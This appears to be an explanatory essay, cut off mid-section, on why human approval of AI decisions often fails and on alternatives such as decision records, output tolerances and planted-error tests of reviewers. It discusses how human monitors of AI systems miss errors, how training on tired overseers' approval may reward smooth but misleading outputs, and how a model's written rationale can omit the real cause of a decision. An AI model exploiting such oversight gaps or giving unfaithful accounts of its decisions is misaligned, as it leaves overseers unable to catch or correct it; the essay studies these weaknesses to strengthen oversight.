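# Alternatives to human approval of AI decisions: documented decision logic, continuous output checks and tests of reviewer attention

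## What an approval checkpoint is and how a control is judged

Many organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) to make or prepare decisions require a person to look at each output and accept it before it takes effect. This step is an approval checkpoint, though most policies call it "human review" or "human in the loop". For example, a loan officer signs off a credit recommendation, or a claims handler releases a payment. The checkpoint is meant to let somebody with judgment stop a mistake in time and to ensure that somebody answers for the result.

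Critics reply that people often click "accept" without really checking, because the machine is usually right and the queue is long. They propose other controls. A control is a measure that makes a failure less likely or less harmful, and an organisation can test whether it works. An approval checkpoint can also be a control, but only if the organisation knows how many errors its reviewers catch.

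The example here is an invented insurer whose AI system decides 500 claims a day and gets 2% of them wrong. On an average day, ten customers are wrongly refused or receive a payment their policy does not cover, and the other 490 receive the correct decision. A reviewer must approve every decision.

### Approval, monitoring, sampling and later review

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor what the system does and intervene when their judgment, a set criterion or the law requires it. An approval checkpoint combines monitoring and intervention in every case. Other arrangements separate them, but organisations tend to use the same words for all these arrangements.

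The clearest way to tell approval from monitoring is to ask, as Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) do of any such design in *Humanwashing*, whether the machine acts unless somebody halts it or needs a positive instruction. At an approval checkpoint, a claim is not paid until the reviewer approves it. Under monitoring with power to intervene, often called "human on the loop", the claim is paid unless the supervisor stops it, though the screen and the supervisor may be identical to those at an approval checkpoint. In practice, a reviewer who accepts a claim every few seconds has more or less recreated the machine that acts unless halted.

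Reviewing a sample is even weaker as prevention. If the insurer's staff check 50 of the 500 claims at random, they will see on average one of the ten wrong decisions, and the other nine will go through unreviewed. A sample can still be used to estimate the error rate. *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, by Matthew Arthurs in Insurance Thought Leadership, describes how an insurer gradually gets into this position. AI raises output from 1,000 to 5,000 decisions a week, the review team stays the same size, and the share reviewed falls from 10% to 5%. The company can still point to a documented human review. Arthurs doesn't object to sampling itself, only to treating a sample of decisions as a system for governing them.

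Review after the fact cannot prevent a harmful action, but it may repair the damage. For example, a review a month later can reopen a wrongful refusal if the customer has not given up by then. According to an article on the legal site Mondaq, advance approval may prevent an action, monitoring may detect it, and a later rollback may contain its effects, so using one label for all three hides which risk the organisation has reduced.

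Case-by-case approval is also poorly suited to finding failures that appear only as patterns across many cases. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, where a person corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, where people review aggregate behaviour over days or weeks and retrain or redesign the system. For example, someone reviewing a single claim cannot see that refusals in one postcode have doubled since March.

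### The control as stated, as operated and as evidenced

Auditors have long assessed a control's design, implementation and operating effectiveness separately. Operating effectiveness is whether evidence shows that the control does in practice what its description says. The Mondaq article applies this approach to AI by distinguishing the stated control, the operating control and the evidence of its operation.

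The insurer's stated control is a line in the claims manual saying that a claims handler approves every AI decision. The operating control is whatever makes that line true in practice. It depends on whether the handler sees the policy and the photographs or only a recommended amount, and on whether the handler can refuse a recommendation without having to explain a missed target. It also depends on time, since a single reviewer with 500 claims in an eight-hour day has about 58 seconds for each. The Mondaq article observes that a reviewer who may formally reject an output but must clear several hundred items by evening works in a different control environment from one with the time and backing to disagree.

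Evidence of operation is the record that the mechanism worked. It includes approvals, overrides, test results and some trace of what the reviewer considered. In *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO) asks for a log of overrides with the reasons, a test plan that fixes the sample size, target accuracy and tolerance, and a manageable caseload for reviewers. A log of approvals alone shows only that a person's credentials appeared at the right point in the process, and a thoroughly documented process can still be ineffective.

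A human review can catch an error and still fail as a control. In *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, Hopkins describes JMOR Properties v Artist Alley Townhomes, in which a Florida lawyer told an appeal court that he had found invented authorities in an AI-generated draft, removed them and prepared a corrected version. The uncorrected draft reached the court anyway. By the lawyer's account, the review had caught the error, but nothing tied the approval to the document that was filed. Hopkins, who has a background in operational risk, would therefore attach each approval to a specific version, and would also want proof that reviewers catch realistic failures under their normal working conditions.

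The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) similarly warned that just including a human is unlikely to prevent a system from producing wrongful or harmful outcomes, often because the organisation has implemented the oversight poorly or lacks control over the system.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Psychologists and human-factors researchers have names for several ways in which a willing, competent reviewer can fail.

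Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. For example, a claims handler looking at a photograph of a dented left door might approve a payment that the system recommended for the right one. A Singapore government notice, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, links the bias to people's over-trust in systems that have performed reliably in the past.

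Vigilance decrement is the decline in detection over time during a monotonous monitoring task. For example, a reviewer checks the 400th claim of the day less well than the 40th. Gaube and colleagues say people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring.

The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss more targets when targets are rare. The insurer's reviewer sees 49 correct decisions for every wrong one, and a better model would make the wrong ones even rarer. Patrick Hall, chief AI officer at the George Washington University School of Business, said in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* that somebody who checks a thing every day and never finds anything wrong will stop paying attention.

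For its *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), Wolters Kluwer asked 230 US bank professionals in April 2026 which human factor posed the greatest risk to their AI safety framework. Automation bias came first with 34%, ahead of misaligned incentives (27%), a skills gap (21%) and "shadow AI", the unauthorised use of AI tools (17%). Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, told American Banker that she had expected skills or incentives to come first, and that staff whom a bank rewards for speed will probably defer to the machine. The top two answers may therefore partly overlap. The survey is evidence only of concern, because it did not measure how often reviewers deferred to AI. Respondents also had to choose one of four answers, and Wolters Kluwer sells compliance services to banks.

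### When review removes more errors than it adds

Two numbers describe how well a reviewer performs. The catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer detects. The false alarm rate is the share of correct AI outputs that the reviewer rejects. Because correct outputs far outnumber wrong ones, even a low false alarm rate can mean many mistaken rejections, yet discussions of human oversight focus on the catch rate and tend to overlook false alarms.

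Suppose the insurer's reviewer catches 60% of the errors, so six of the ten wrong decisions get fixed and four pass. If the same reviewer also overturns 1% of the 490 correct decisions, that adds about five new errors. The day ends with roughly nine wrong decisions instead of the ten the machine alone would have left, so the insurer has paid for 500 reviews for a net reduction of about one error.

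The general condition, if all errors cost the same and every error the reviewer catches ends in a correct decision, is that review helps only when

error rate × catch rate > (1 − error rate) × false alarm rate.

For the insurer, the left side is 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.0120 and the right side is 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098, so review helps slightly. If the false alarm rate rises above about 1.2%, review does net harm. It also does net harm if the AI system improves to an error rate of 1%. The system then makes five wrong decisions a day. The reviewer corrects three of them but makes about five correct decisions wrong, leaving customers with about seven wrong decisions. This assumes that the reviewer performs as well as before, which the prevalence effect gives reason to doubt.

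Ordinary performance statistics would not show any of this. The reviewer in the example decides 98.2% of claims correctly, while a person who approves everything without reading it decides 98.0% correctly. The reviewer's override rate, the share of AI outputs changed or rejected, is 2.2%. This looks reassuring because it is close to the true error rate of 2.0%, but only slightly more than half of those overrides are correct.

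Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgments on uncertain evidence, separates two things that these statistics combine. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell wrong outputs from correct ones, and response bias is how readily the person reports an error given the same evidence. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose the theory as the framework for human oversight of AI. They apply it to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, though someone must first choose a standard of fairness.

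In the usual version of the theory, the apparent evidence of a problem follows one bell curve for correct outputs and another, shifted upwards, for wrong ones. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The reviewer rejects any output whose apparent evidence is above a cut-off called the criterion. A catch rate of 60% with a false alarm rate of 1% implies a d′ of about 2.6. In the table, sensitivity stays at that value and only the criterion changes, as might happen if a manager told the reviewer to be more or less suspicious.

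| Reviewer | Errors caught, of 10 | Correct decisions overturned, of 490 | Wrong decisions left | Cost if a missed error counts ten times as much as a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Slow to overturn | 4 | 1 | 7 | 61 |
| As in the example | 6 | 5 | 9 | 45 |
| Quick to overturn | 8 | 20 | 22 | 40 |

The suspicious reviewer, who catches eight errors in ten, is far worse than no reviewer if a missed error and a false alarm are equally bad, but is the best of the options compared if a missed error is ten times as bad. An instruction to "check more carefully" may therefore do good or harm, depending on how bad the organisation considers each kind of mistake, which it may never have written down, and on whether the instruction raises the reviewer's sensitivity or only moves the criterion.

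Raising a reviewer's sensitivity usually requires information from outside the document. In Arbuckle v Tanner, another case that Hopkins describes, AI-generated court transcripts carried the name and registration number of a real transcriber who had never worked on them. Opposing counsel discovered the problem by obtaining an independent transcript and comparing the two, which revealed 39 discrepancies. Extra material of the wrong kind could make review worse. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which deals with language models as overseers, sets out the hypothesis that longer traces of the work make the overseer more likely to reject answers and raise false alarms on correct ones, without necessarily reducing its ability to tell good from bad.

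The condition above leaves out the time that checking takes. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) offers a simple model of it, which omits false alarms and isn't based on data about human reviewers. In the model, checking is worthwhile only if the error rate exceeds the average time needed to find an error, divided by the extra time it takes to deal with a missed error rather than a caught one. With Lijo's illustrative figures (five minutes to find an error, ten to repair it, 600 to clean up after a missed one), the break-even error rate is about 0.85%. The insurer's error rate of 2% is higher, so its reviewers should check. With the same figures, the best checking time is a little over four minutes a claim, or about 36 hours of work a day, and would find 58% of the errors. In this model, a reviewer who believed the error rate was a tenth of its true value would rationally not check at all.

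### The proposed alternatives

The critics mostly want to keep people involved but to stop relying on the approval itself. Their proposals are for three controls.

- **Documented decision logic** means writing down the inputs, rules, thresholds and model steps that lead from a case to an output; Arthurs reports that the US insurance commissioners' association, the NAIC, tells insurers to expect requests for much of this material, including descriptions of their models and the origins of their data.
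- **Continuous output checks** compare what the system produces with expected parameters, the ranges and rates within which the organisation has decided in advance that outputs should fall; Arthurs calls for such tolerances in insurance, and Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, endorses monitoring for patterns across thousands of decisions that no individual reviewer could see.
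- **Tests of reviewer attention** put planted errors, mistakes known to the tester, into the reviewer's queue and count how many the reviewer catches; Neely and the consultant Leigh Coney, whom American Banker quotes, both recommend them, and Singapore's IMDA, the state agency for digital media, asks more broadly for regular audits of whether human oversight remains effective.

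## How often human reviewers catch AI errors

The case against nominal approval rests on three claims: reviewers miss many AI errors, they miss more as the system improves or the volume grows, and instructions and training do not solve this. If all three are true, an organisation cannot fix its approval checkpoint by asking reviewers to take more care, and should put its effort into other controls. Yet, according to BMJ Future Health (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before use.

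Experiments strongly support the claim that reviewers miss many errors. The evidence that better systems make this worse is more indirect, and the claim about training is stronger than the research supports.

### How many errors get through

The experiment closest to an ordinary approval checkpoint is by Biro and colleagues (2025). In a simulation, they gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and send. Four drafts contained a serious mistake. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the mistakes: one draft misspelt the name of a medicine, one gave outdated COVID-19 vaccination advice, one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

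At least 13 of 20 doctors missed the error in each of four AI-generated drafts, and the average doctor missed two thirds of the errors, according to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Only one doctor addressed all four. Medical Economics reports that 35% to 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts without any edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft without correcting the error. An edit is therefore poor evidence that the reviewer checked the substance.

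The two-thirds figure is rough because it comes from 20 doctors and four errors, and it depends on which errors the researchers chose. All the doctors worked from drafts, so we also don't know how many would have made the same mistakes unaided. A doctor who hasn't heard that the vaccination guidance changed will get it wrong with or without AI. But if the insurer's reviewer did as badly, catching a third of the ten daily errors while still overturning 1% of the correct decisions, review would remove about three errors a day and add about five, leaving customers worse off than with no review.

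Radiologists often failed to correct wrong suggestions in a study by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias in medicine. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that they believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly.

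Experience more than doubled the catch rate, but the rate was still below half. The radiologists also rejected nearly one in five correct suggestions, far above the 1% false alarm rate assumed for the insurer. According to the review, the AI was simulated, so the figures describe how people respond to advice they believe comes from a machine and may not apply to a product in daily use.

Human reviewers also missed computer errors before current AI. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a 2004 study by Alberdi and colleagues in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong computer advice on mammograms in 33% to 48% of cases.

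These reviewers may have failed only because medical errors can be hard to see. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, used an easy task. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with five answers, each already labelled correct or incorrect, and a proposed score of 5 out of 10. The researchers randomly varied whether teachers were told that the score came from a colleague or from an AI system. They also randomly varied whether the exercise had four correct answers and deserved 8, or had one and deserved 2. Each teacher then entered a grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the deserved one. A teacher who kept the 5 would be three points off in either case.

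| Proposed score | Average distance from the fair grade, "colleague" label | Average distance, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.94 | 1.82 |

For the harsh score, the researchers report that the AI label widened the gap by 22%. That figure comes from a regression that adjusts for the teachers' characteristics and estimates the difference at 0.30 points. The raw averages differ by 14%. For the lenient score, the difference between labels was not statistically significant.

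The researchers emphasise the effect of the AI label, but the teachers' performance under either label seems to me more worrying. They could work out the right grade from a checklist, yet the average teacher's grade was still about halfway from the right grade to the erroneous one when the error was harsh, and more than halfway when it was lenient. Much of this apparent deference to machines may be deference to any number already on the page, which psychologists call anchoring. Some of it may also be disagreement with the benchmark, since several teachers commented that they consider illness or family circumstances when grading, which a checklist ignores. However, the effect of the AI label remained when the researchers moved the "fair" grade by a point in either direction.

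The AI label increased the influence of a harsh score but not of a lenient one. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, suggests that this is because people read strictness as competence. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than for the main result, because the teachers rated the grader's ability only after entering their own grade. The label's effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, although Goulas and colleagues warn that some of these group differences are uncertain. If the finding applied to the insurer, a handler would be less likely to correct a wrongful refusal proposed by an AI system than one proposed by a colleague.

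Each teacher graded one exercise, and the grades affected no real pupil. The experiment therefore did not measure how well reviewers catch errors after hundreds of cases in a day.

### When the system improves, and when it then fails

Reviewers could catch a smaller share of an AI system's errors as the system improves. Its errors become rarer, which should lower the catch rate because people tend to miss rare targets more often. This prevalence effect is known mostly from search tasks such as airport baggage screening. The remaining errors may also be more plausible, and the system's output may come to depend on knowledge the reviewer lacks.

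None of the experiments above tests whether reviewers catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. Faulty outputs made up 22% of the drafts that Biro's doctors saw and 30% of the later mammograms, compared with 2% of the insurer's claims. Biro and colleagues suggest, in a passage quoted by Medical Economics, that seeing many good drafts may have made the doctors less vigilant. But every doctor saw the same share of faulty drafts, so the study couldn't test this explanation. If rarity does lower the catch rate, the experiments overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch in practice.

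More evidence comes from research on scalable oversight, meaning methods that would let people check AI systems more capable than themselves. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people in conversation with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone, which suggested that people were catching the model's mistakes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, re-examined the transcripts from that study. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had taken fewer turns in the conversation (4.5 on average, against 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly), and accuracy was highest where people had not talked to the model at all.

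Recchia and colleagues infer that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. The transcripts don't prove this, because long conversations may simply be a sign of hard questions. But the strategy would explain the good results even if nobody detected an error. It stops working as models improve, because the reviewer contributes only by knowing things the model doesn't, and there are fewer of those with each new model.

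A review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), cited by Recchia and colleagues, found that people and AI together did better than either alone when people were better at the task, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is a problem for approval checkpoints, because organisations mostly want to automate tasks that the AI does well. The review also found no overall gain or loss from combining people and AI in the studies from 2022 and 2023, so the average may have changed with the technology or the tasks.

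An earlier, longer version of the *Confirmation Bias* paper, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), describes how Khan and colleagues studied plausible errors by varying the strength of an AI adviser that argued for one answer to a judge. Judges agreed more with the stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result. In experiments of this type, the adviser argues for the wrong answer about half the time. In ordinary use, a stronger system would be wrong less often, so its extra persuasiveness would usually push reviewers towards the right decision.

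Recchia and colleagues cite a systematic review by Lyell and Coiera (2017), which found that cognitive load, the mental effort a person's tasks demand at once, makes automation bias worse. A long queue of claims can create such a load, but the insurer can't determine from a review of this kind how many claims are too many.

A falling catch rate need not cause harm while the system keeps improving. Suppose the insurer's error rate drops from 2% to 1% and the reviewer, who now sees fewer errors, catches 40% of them instead of 60%. Three errors a day get past the reviewer, down from four. But if the system later deteriorates to an error rate of 10%, a reviewer who still catches 40% would miss 30 errors a day and might not realise that anything had changed.

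*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a randomised study in npj Digital Medicine (November 2026) that Neely summarises, tested whether physicians notice when an AI becomes less reliable. The researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped to classify heart sounds, and cut its reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. By Neely's account, the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six physicians (12.5%) said without being asked that the system had got worse, and 18 (37.5%) said so when the researchers asked directly.

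The physicians seem to have overruled the AI too often while it worked and not often enough once it had failed. If the 81% accuracy refers to the first block, as the account implies, they did worse there than if they had accepted every answer from the AI, which was right 90% of the time. In the last block every AI answer was wrong, so physicians could classify a case correctly only by overruling the AI. Their 58% accuracy means that they did this more often than not.

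Most of the physicians rejected many wrong answers but did not report that the system was broken, which I find most telling. A claims handler could likewise correct several odd refusals in a morning without telling anyone that the system needs attention.

The study has limits, most of which Neely lists. It tested one diagnostic skill in a laboratory, 38% of the participants were still in training, and the AI failed far more abruptly than most systems do in practice. In the last block the researchers also mismatched the audio and visual cues, so the AI's reliability may not be the only cause of the fall in accuracy. The researchers call their results initial evidence. Neely doubts that claims assessors with fifty approvals a day would outperform these physicians, who at least knew they were being tested. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody has run the same experiment on claims assessors.

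### Warnings, forced reflection and training

The simplest remedy is to tell reviewers that the system makes mistakes, and this has some effect. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which about 200 people classified samples with the help of biased AI advice. Afterwards, 93% of those who had been warned said they had detected errors, compared with 82% of those who had not. According to the paper's full title, the warning also "mitigates human acquisition of AI bias".

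Knowing that a system makes mistakes is still easier than spotting a particular one. Among people who had noticed mistakes, those who had been warned and those who hadn't gave similar estimates of how common they were (24% and 21%, a difference that chance could explain). People who accepted the biased advice most freely also tended to find it the most helpful. The doctors in Biro's study were similar as a group, with 90% saying they trusted the AI's performance. An organisation that surveys its reviewers about the tool will learn very little about how often they catch errors.

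More time and better research tools do not necessarily help either. In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 two-option questions each over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw a long answer by GPT-4, knew the model was usually but not always right, and could check its claims online. Half also received questions, written by the same model, meant to guide their research towards any weak points.

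This guidance produced no overall advantage. In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when that answer was wrong. The researchers connect this with confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. They had chosen the sample size to detect a gain of about four questions in 48, so they may have missed a smaller benefit. The participants were also not experts in these subjects. A claims handler who knows the policy wording should be harder to mislead than a freelancer reading about surgery for the first time.

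In an earlier experiment testing a different aid, the same team asked 192 people difficult two-option questions and let them talk to a language model that got 75% right on its own. People with this help got 69% right, so they would have done better to accept all the model's answers. Those who first read the model's arguments for both options got 73%, which is not reliably different from the model alone. According to the 2025 version, reading both sides improved accuracy when the model was wrong but brought no overall advantage. In signal detection terms, the arguments may have made people more suspicious without making them much better at telling wrong answers from right ones.

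Cognitive forcing changes the review procedure so that the reviewer has to think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, which use checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" or a rule that a doctor must name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. A reviewer of AI decisions might have to record a view before seeing the AI's recommendation, or might be asked why the recommendation could be wrong.

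Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that forcing functions reduced overreliance on AI compared with interfaces that only explained the AI's suggestions. However, the versions that reduced overreliance most were often the ones users found frustrating or cumbersome. An insurer that measures its handlers by claims per hour would probably hear the same complaints and might well turn the forcing functions off.

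The heart-sound study seriously weakens the case for the best-known version of the idea, in which reviewers form their own view before they see the AI's answer. Neely reports that this did not improve physicians' performance, and that in the final block, where the AI was always wrong, physicians who formed their own view first scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

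This is hard to explain, because if committing to a view made people stubborn, it should have helped most when the machine was always wrong. With 48 physicians split between the groups, the 13-point gap could be partly due to chance, so I would not conclude that forming a view first makes reviewers worse, but the insurer shouldn't assume that it makes them better. Recording first views would still let the insurer count how often handlers abandon a correct judgment after seeing the AI's.

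None of these experiments tested a training course. Megalokonomou told Monash Business School that "it's not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong", and her team is developing a programme that shows teachers how and when their own judgment is likely to go wrong. Her experiment included neither a warning nor a course, so her statement is an informed opinion. The nearest thing to evidence about training is the effect of experience, which is mixed. Very experienced radiologists caught far more errors than beginners, but years of teaching made no significant difference to how the Greek teachers responded to the AI label. Critics can fairly say that a warning or a forced first opinion is not enough by itself, but not yet that training fails.

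### Whether overseeing wears down the overseer

The effects of even good training might not last. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their paper is about AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own and occasionally stop to ask for permission.

They argue that an overseer must be able to follow the agent's plan, know the work well enough to recognise a bad step, and stay alert enough to intervene. These abilities fade without practice, and approving somebody else's steps gives little of it, so the overseer is least prepared for the rare cases that matter most. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial automation as an irony of automation, because the more the machine does, the less fit the operator is to take over.

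Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on human approval. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward smooth summaries and simplified plans, which make careful oversight even harder.

Researchers have observed experienced software developers taking shortcuts when they oversee coding agents, such as treating the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. Studies of people who use AI over long periods report weaker critical thinking and a loss of skill. One study of essay writing found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model. Mitchell and colleagues call this finding initial evidence. Some developers also complain that the constant approving is stultifying.

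The slogan extends these findings by analogy. Writing an essay with AI is different from checking an AI's work, and reviewers who take shortcuts may be responding sensibly to a long queue rather than losing ability. To show that overseeing AI itself causes a loss of ability, researchers would need to measure the share of errors the same people catch before and after months of approving AI work, and compare them with colleagues who kept doing the work by hand. Mitchell and colleagues cite no such study, call for more research, and present the feedback loop only as a potential one.

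The paper also answers the objection that people will adapt to AI agents, as they learned to judge search results. It argues that a search engine returns pages for the user to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a long plan is under way, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. This is a good reason to expect slow adaptation, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. A second objection is that better-aligned systems will make vigilant oversight unnecessary. The paper replies that nobody has demonstrated the advances this assumes, and that training on user preferences won't produce them if users prefer fluent and agreeable answers.

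I think the argument is plausible enough to justify precautions that take little effort. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI. If the insurer's handlers decided a few claims a week unaided, they would stay in practice, and the insurer would see whether their judgment was getting worse.

### What can be said for the reviewers

High approval rates, such as those among users of coding agents, don't prove that nobody is checking, though critics often cite them as proof. The approval rate is 100% minus the override rate, so it proves as little about the quality of review. The insurer's system is right 98% of the time, so a perfect reviewer would approve 98.0% of its decisions. A mediocre reviewer who catches a third of the errors and overturns 1% of the correct decisions would approve 98.4%, and one who never reads anything would approve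 100%.

More rejections would not necessarily be an improvement. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes physicians who frequently dismiss accurate AI suggestions in favour of their first impressions, and accept wrong ones that match their existing views. A manager who responds to the experiments by demanding more overrides could easily cause reviewers to reject more accurate suggestions.

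Laboratory tasks also differ from real work in ways that could make reviewers catch more errors or fewer. Nobody is harmed if a participant misses an error in a simulation, and a doctor with a real patient can open the full record, ring a colleague or think about the case overnight. Some errors that one reviewer misses will be caught later, as when a pharmacist queries a misspelt medicine. But participants know they are being studied, and they see far more errors than they would at work. Goulas and colleagues write that, outside their experiment, real ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue might either increase reliance on AI or prompt more independent judgment. My guess is that busy reviewers at work do worse than these participants on routine errors and better on errors that frighten them, but no study here measures either.

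Reviewers sometimes stop serious errors. The UK AI Security Institute reported an incident in July 2026 in which a human maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes a software project accepts, rejected malicious code. We can't calculate a catch rate from such cases, because the errors that everyone missed may never be discovered.

A reviewer who misses most errors can still be worth paying for if the errors are serious enough. Suppose one of the insurer's claims each year contains a mistake that would cost £1 million. A reviewer who catches a third of such mistakes would save about £333,000 a year on average. That would justify having a person review the largest claims, even if approving the several hundred others each day achieves nothing.

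## What it means to document an AI system's decision logic

If reviewers miss many errors, an organisation needs another way to find out why a system made a particular decision. The critics' first proposal is to document the system's decision logic. People use that phrase to mean a specification of the rules, a description of a trained model, a record of each decision, or a rationale written by the model. An insurer could have any of these without the others, and some are more useful than others to a customer whose claim it has wrongly refused.

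### Specifications, model descriptions, records and rationales

A specification sets out in advance what the system should do. It often takes the form of a decision table, in which each row is an if-then rule, such as "if the policy is in force and the repair costs less than £2,000, pay". The Object Management Group, an industry standards body, has maintained a standard for such tables since 2015. Its *Decision Model and Notation* (2024) combines a diagram of how decisions depend on each other and on their inputs with a language precise enough for a computer to execute. According to *Tackling the DMN Challenges with cDMN* (2020), each table's behaviour is governed by a "hit policy", and the same inputs always give the same output under any hit policy.

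An outsider can check a decision table without running the system. *Extracting Process-Aware Decision Models from Object-Centric Process Data* (2024) names consistency, correctness and completeness as the properties that tables help to secure, so an auditor might look for two rows that contradict each other or a type of claim that no row covers. But the table cannot show that the live system follows it, which is a particular problem with language models. *DMN-Guided Prompting* (2025) proposes using decision tables, such as one for loan approvals, to guide a language model's behaviour. A rule engine is software that executes the table's rules directly, whereas a language model receives the table as an instruction in its prompt and may not follow it.

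Model documentation describes a trained model's purpose, data, limits and test results. A recent example is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). According to its change log, OpenAI corrected the model's results on a health benchmark on 22 September because the earlier tests were misconfigured. The card also states that some of the safety tests use deliberately difficult cases, so their error rates do not represent ordinary use. An outsider can therefore check whether the tests resemble the intended use and whether the developer has revised the results. The training data is harder to check because OpenAI says little more than that the datasets were diverse and filtered. Even perfect model documentation describes performance across many cases, so a customer cannot tell from an accuracy of 98% whether her claim is one of the ten that the insurer got wrong today.

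A decision record is the stored account of one decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) uses the term "decision–action lineage" for an extended version that covers the source data, the model's inference, the decision and its effects, with minimum fields for each stage. A good record lets an outsider reconstruct the decision and compare it with the specification. It cannot show that the decision was right, and it omits anything the system never received, such as a photograph the customer forgot to attach.

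Finally, a language model can write a rationale for its own output. Such a rationale is easy to produce and read. An outsider can check whether the facts in it are true and whether they would justify the decision, but not whether the system made the decision because of them.

### One refused claim

Suppose a customer of the insurer claims £1,240 for a dented car door. A language model reads the form and photographs and extracts the relevant facts. A statistical model uses those facts to score, from 0 to 100, how likely the damage is to predate the policy. A rule engine then applies the decision table. The record might look like this.

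| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Claim form, four photographs, repair estimate, policy wording, all stored unaltered |
| Extracted facts | Policy in force; dent in left rear door; rust visible; loss reported nine days after policy began |
| Versions | Language model of 4 August; prompt 14; scoring model 3.2; decision table 9 |
| Score | 74 |
| Threshold | 70 |
| Rule applied | Row 4: if the score is at or above the threshold, refuse |
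| Reasons given | "Rust in the dent indicates that the damage occurred before the policy began." |
| Reviewer's action | Handler opened one photograph and accepted the refusal after 41 seconds |
| Effect | Refusal letter sent the same day |

The rationale is plausible, and there is rust in the photograph. A handler who compared the two would probably accept the refusal. The record is also internally consistent, because 74 is above 70.

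The customer appeals, and an auditor runs the stored facts through the recorded versions of the scoring model and the decision table. The score is again 74 and the result is again a refusal, which confirms that the record contains everything needed to reproduce these steps. The auditor then compares the settings with the specification that the insurer approved. The approved threshold was 80, but somebody typed 70 during a software update. With the threshold set to 80 and everything else unchanged, the system pays the claim.

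The auditor can now replay every claim since the update. If three claims a day scored between 70 and 79 and were refused only because of that score, the insurer would find 60 wrongful refusals over 20 days and could write to all those customers without waiting for them to appeal.

The auditor found the mistake by replaying decisions because the system had departed from its specification. If the insurer had approved a threshold of 70, the auditor would have found no discrepancy. Replaying the decisions with a threshold of 80 would still show that three refusals a day become payments, but not whether refusing or paying is correct. The insurer would need evidence about the damage to determine that, such as a mechanic's inspection of some of the cars.

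The scoring model and the rules can be replayed exactly because they always give the same output for the same input. The language model that read the photographs may give a different output when it is run again. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and even with randomness turned off, small differences in how the provider's computers process a request can change the text. The provider may also have withdrawn the version that the insurer used in August.

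The insurer should therefore store the language model's output as well as its input, so that an auditor can replay every later step exactly. To check how the model read the photographs, the auditor could run the same version on them 20 times. If rust appears in only 13 of the 20 outputs, the refusal depended partly on chance. A single rerun would probably have missed this, because it would have matched the record about two times in three.

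### Whether an explanation names the real cause

A faithful explanation gives the real cause of the output. The rationale about rust was not faithful, or at least left out the decisive part, because the insurer would have paid with the same amount of rust if the threshold had been correct.

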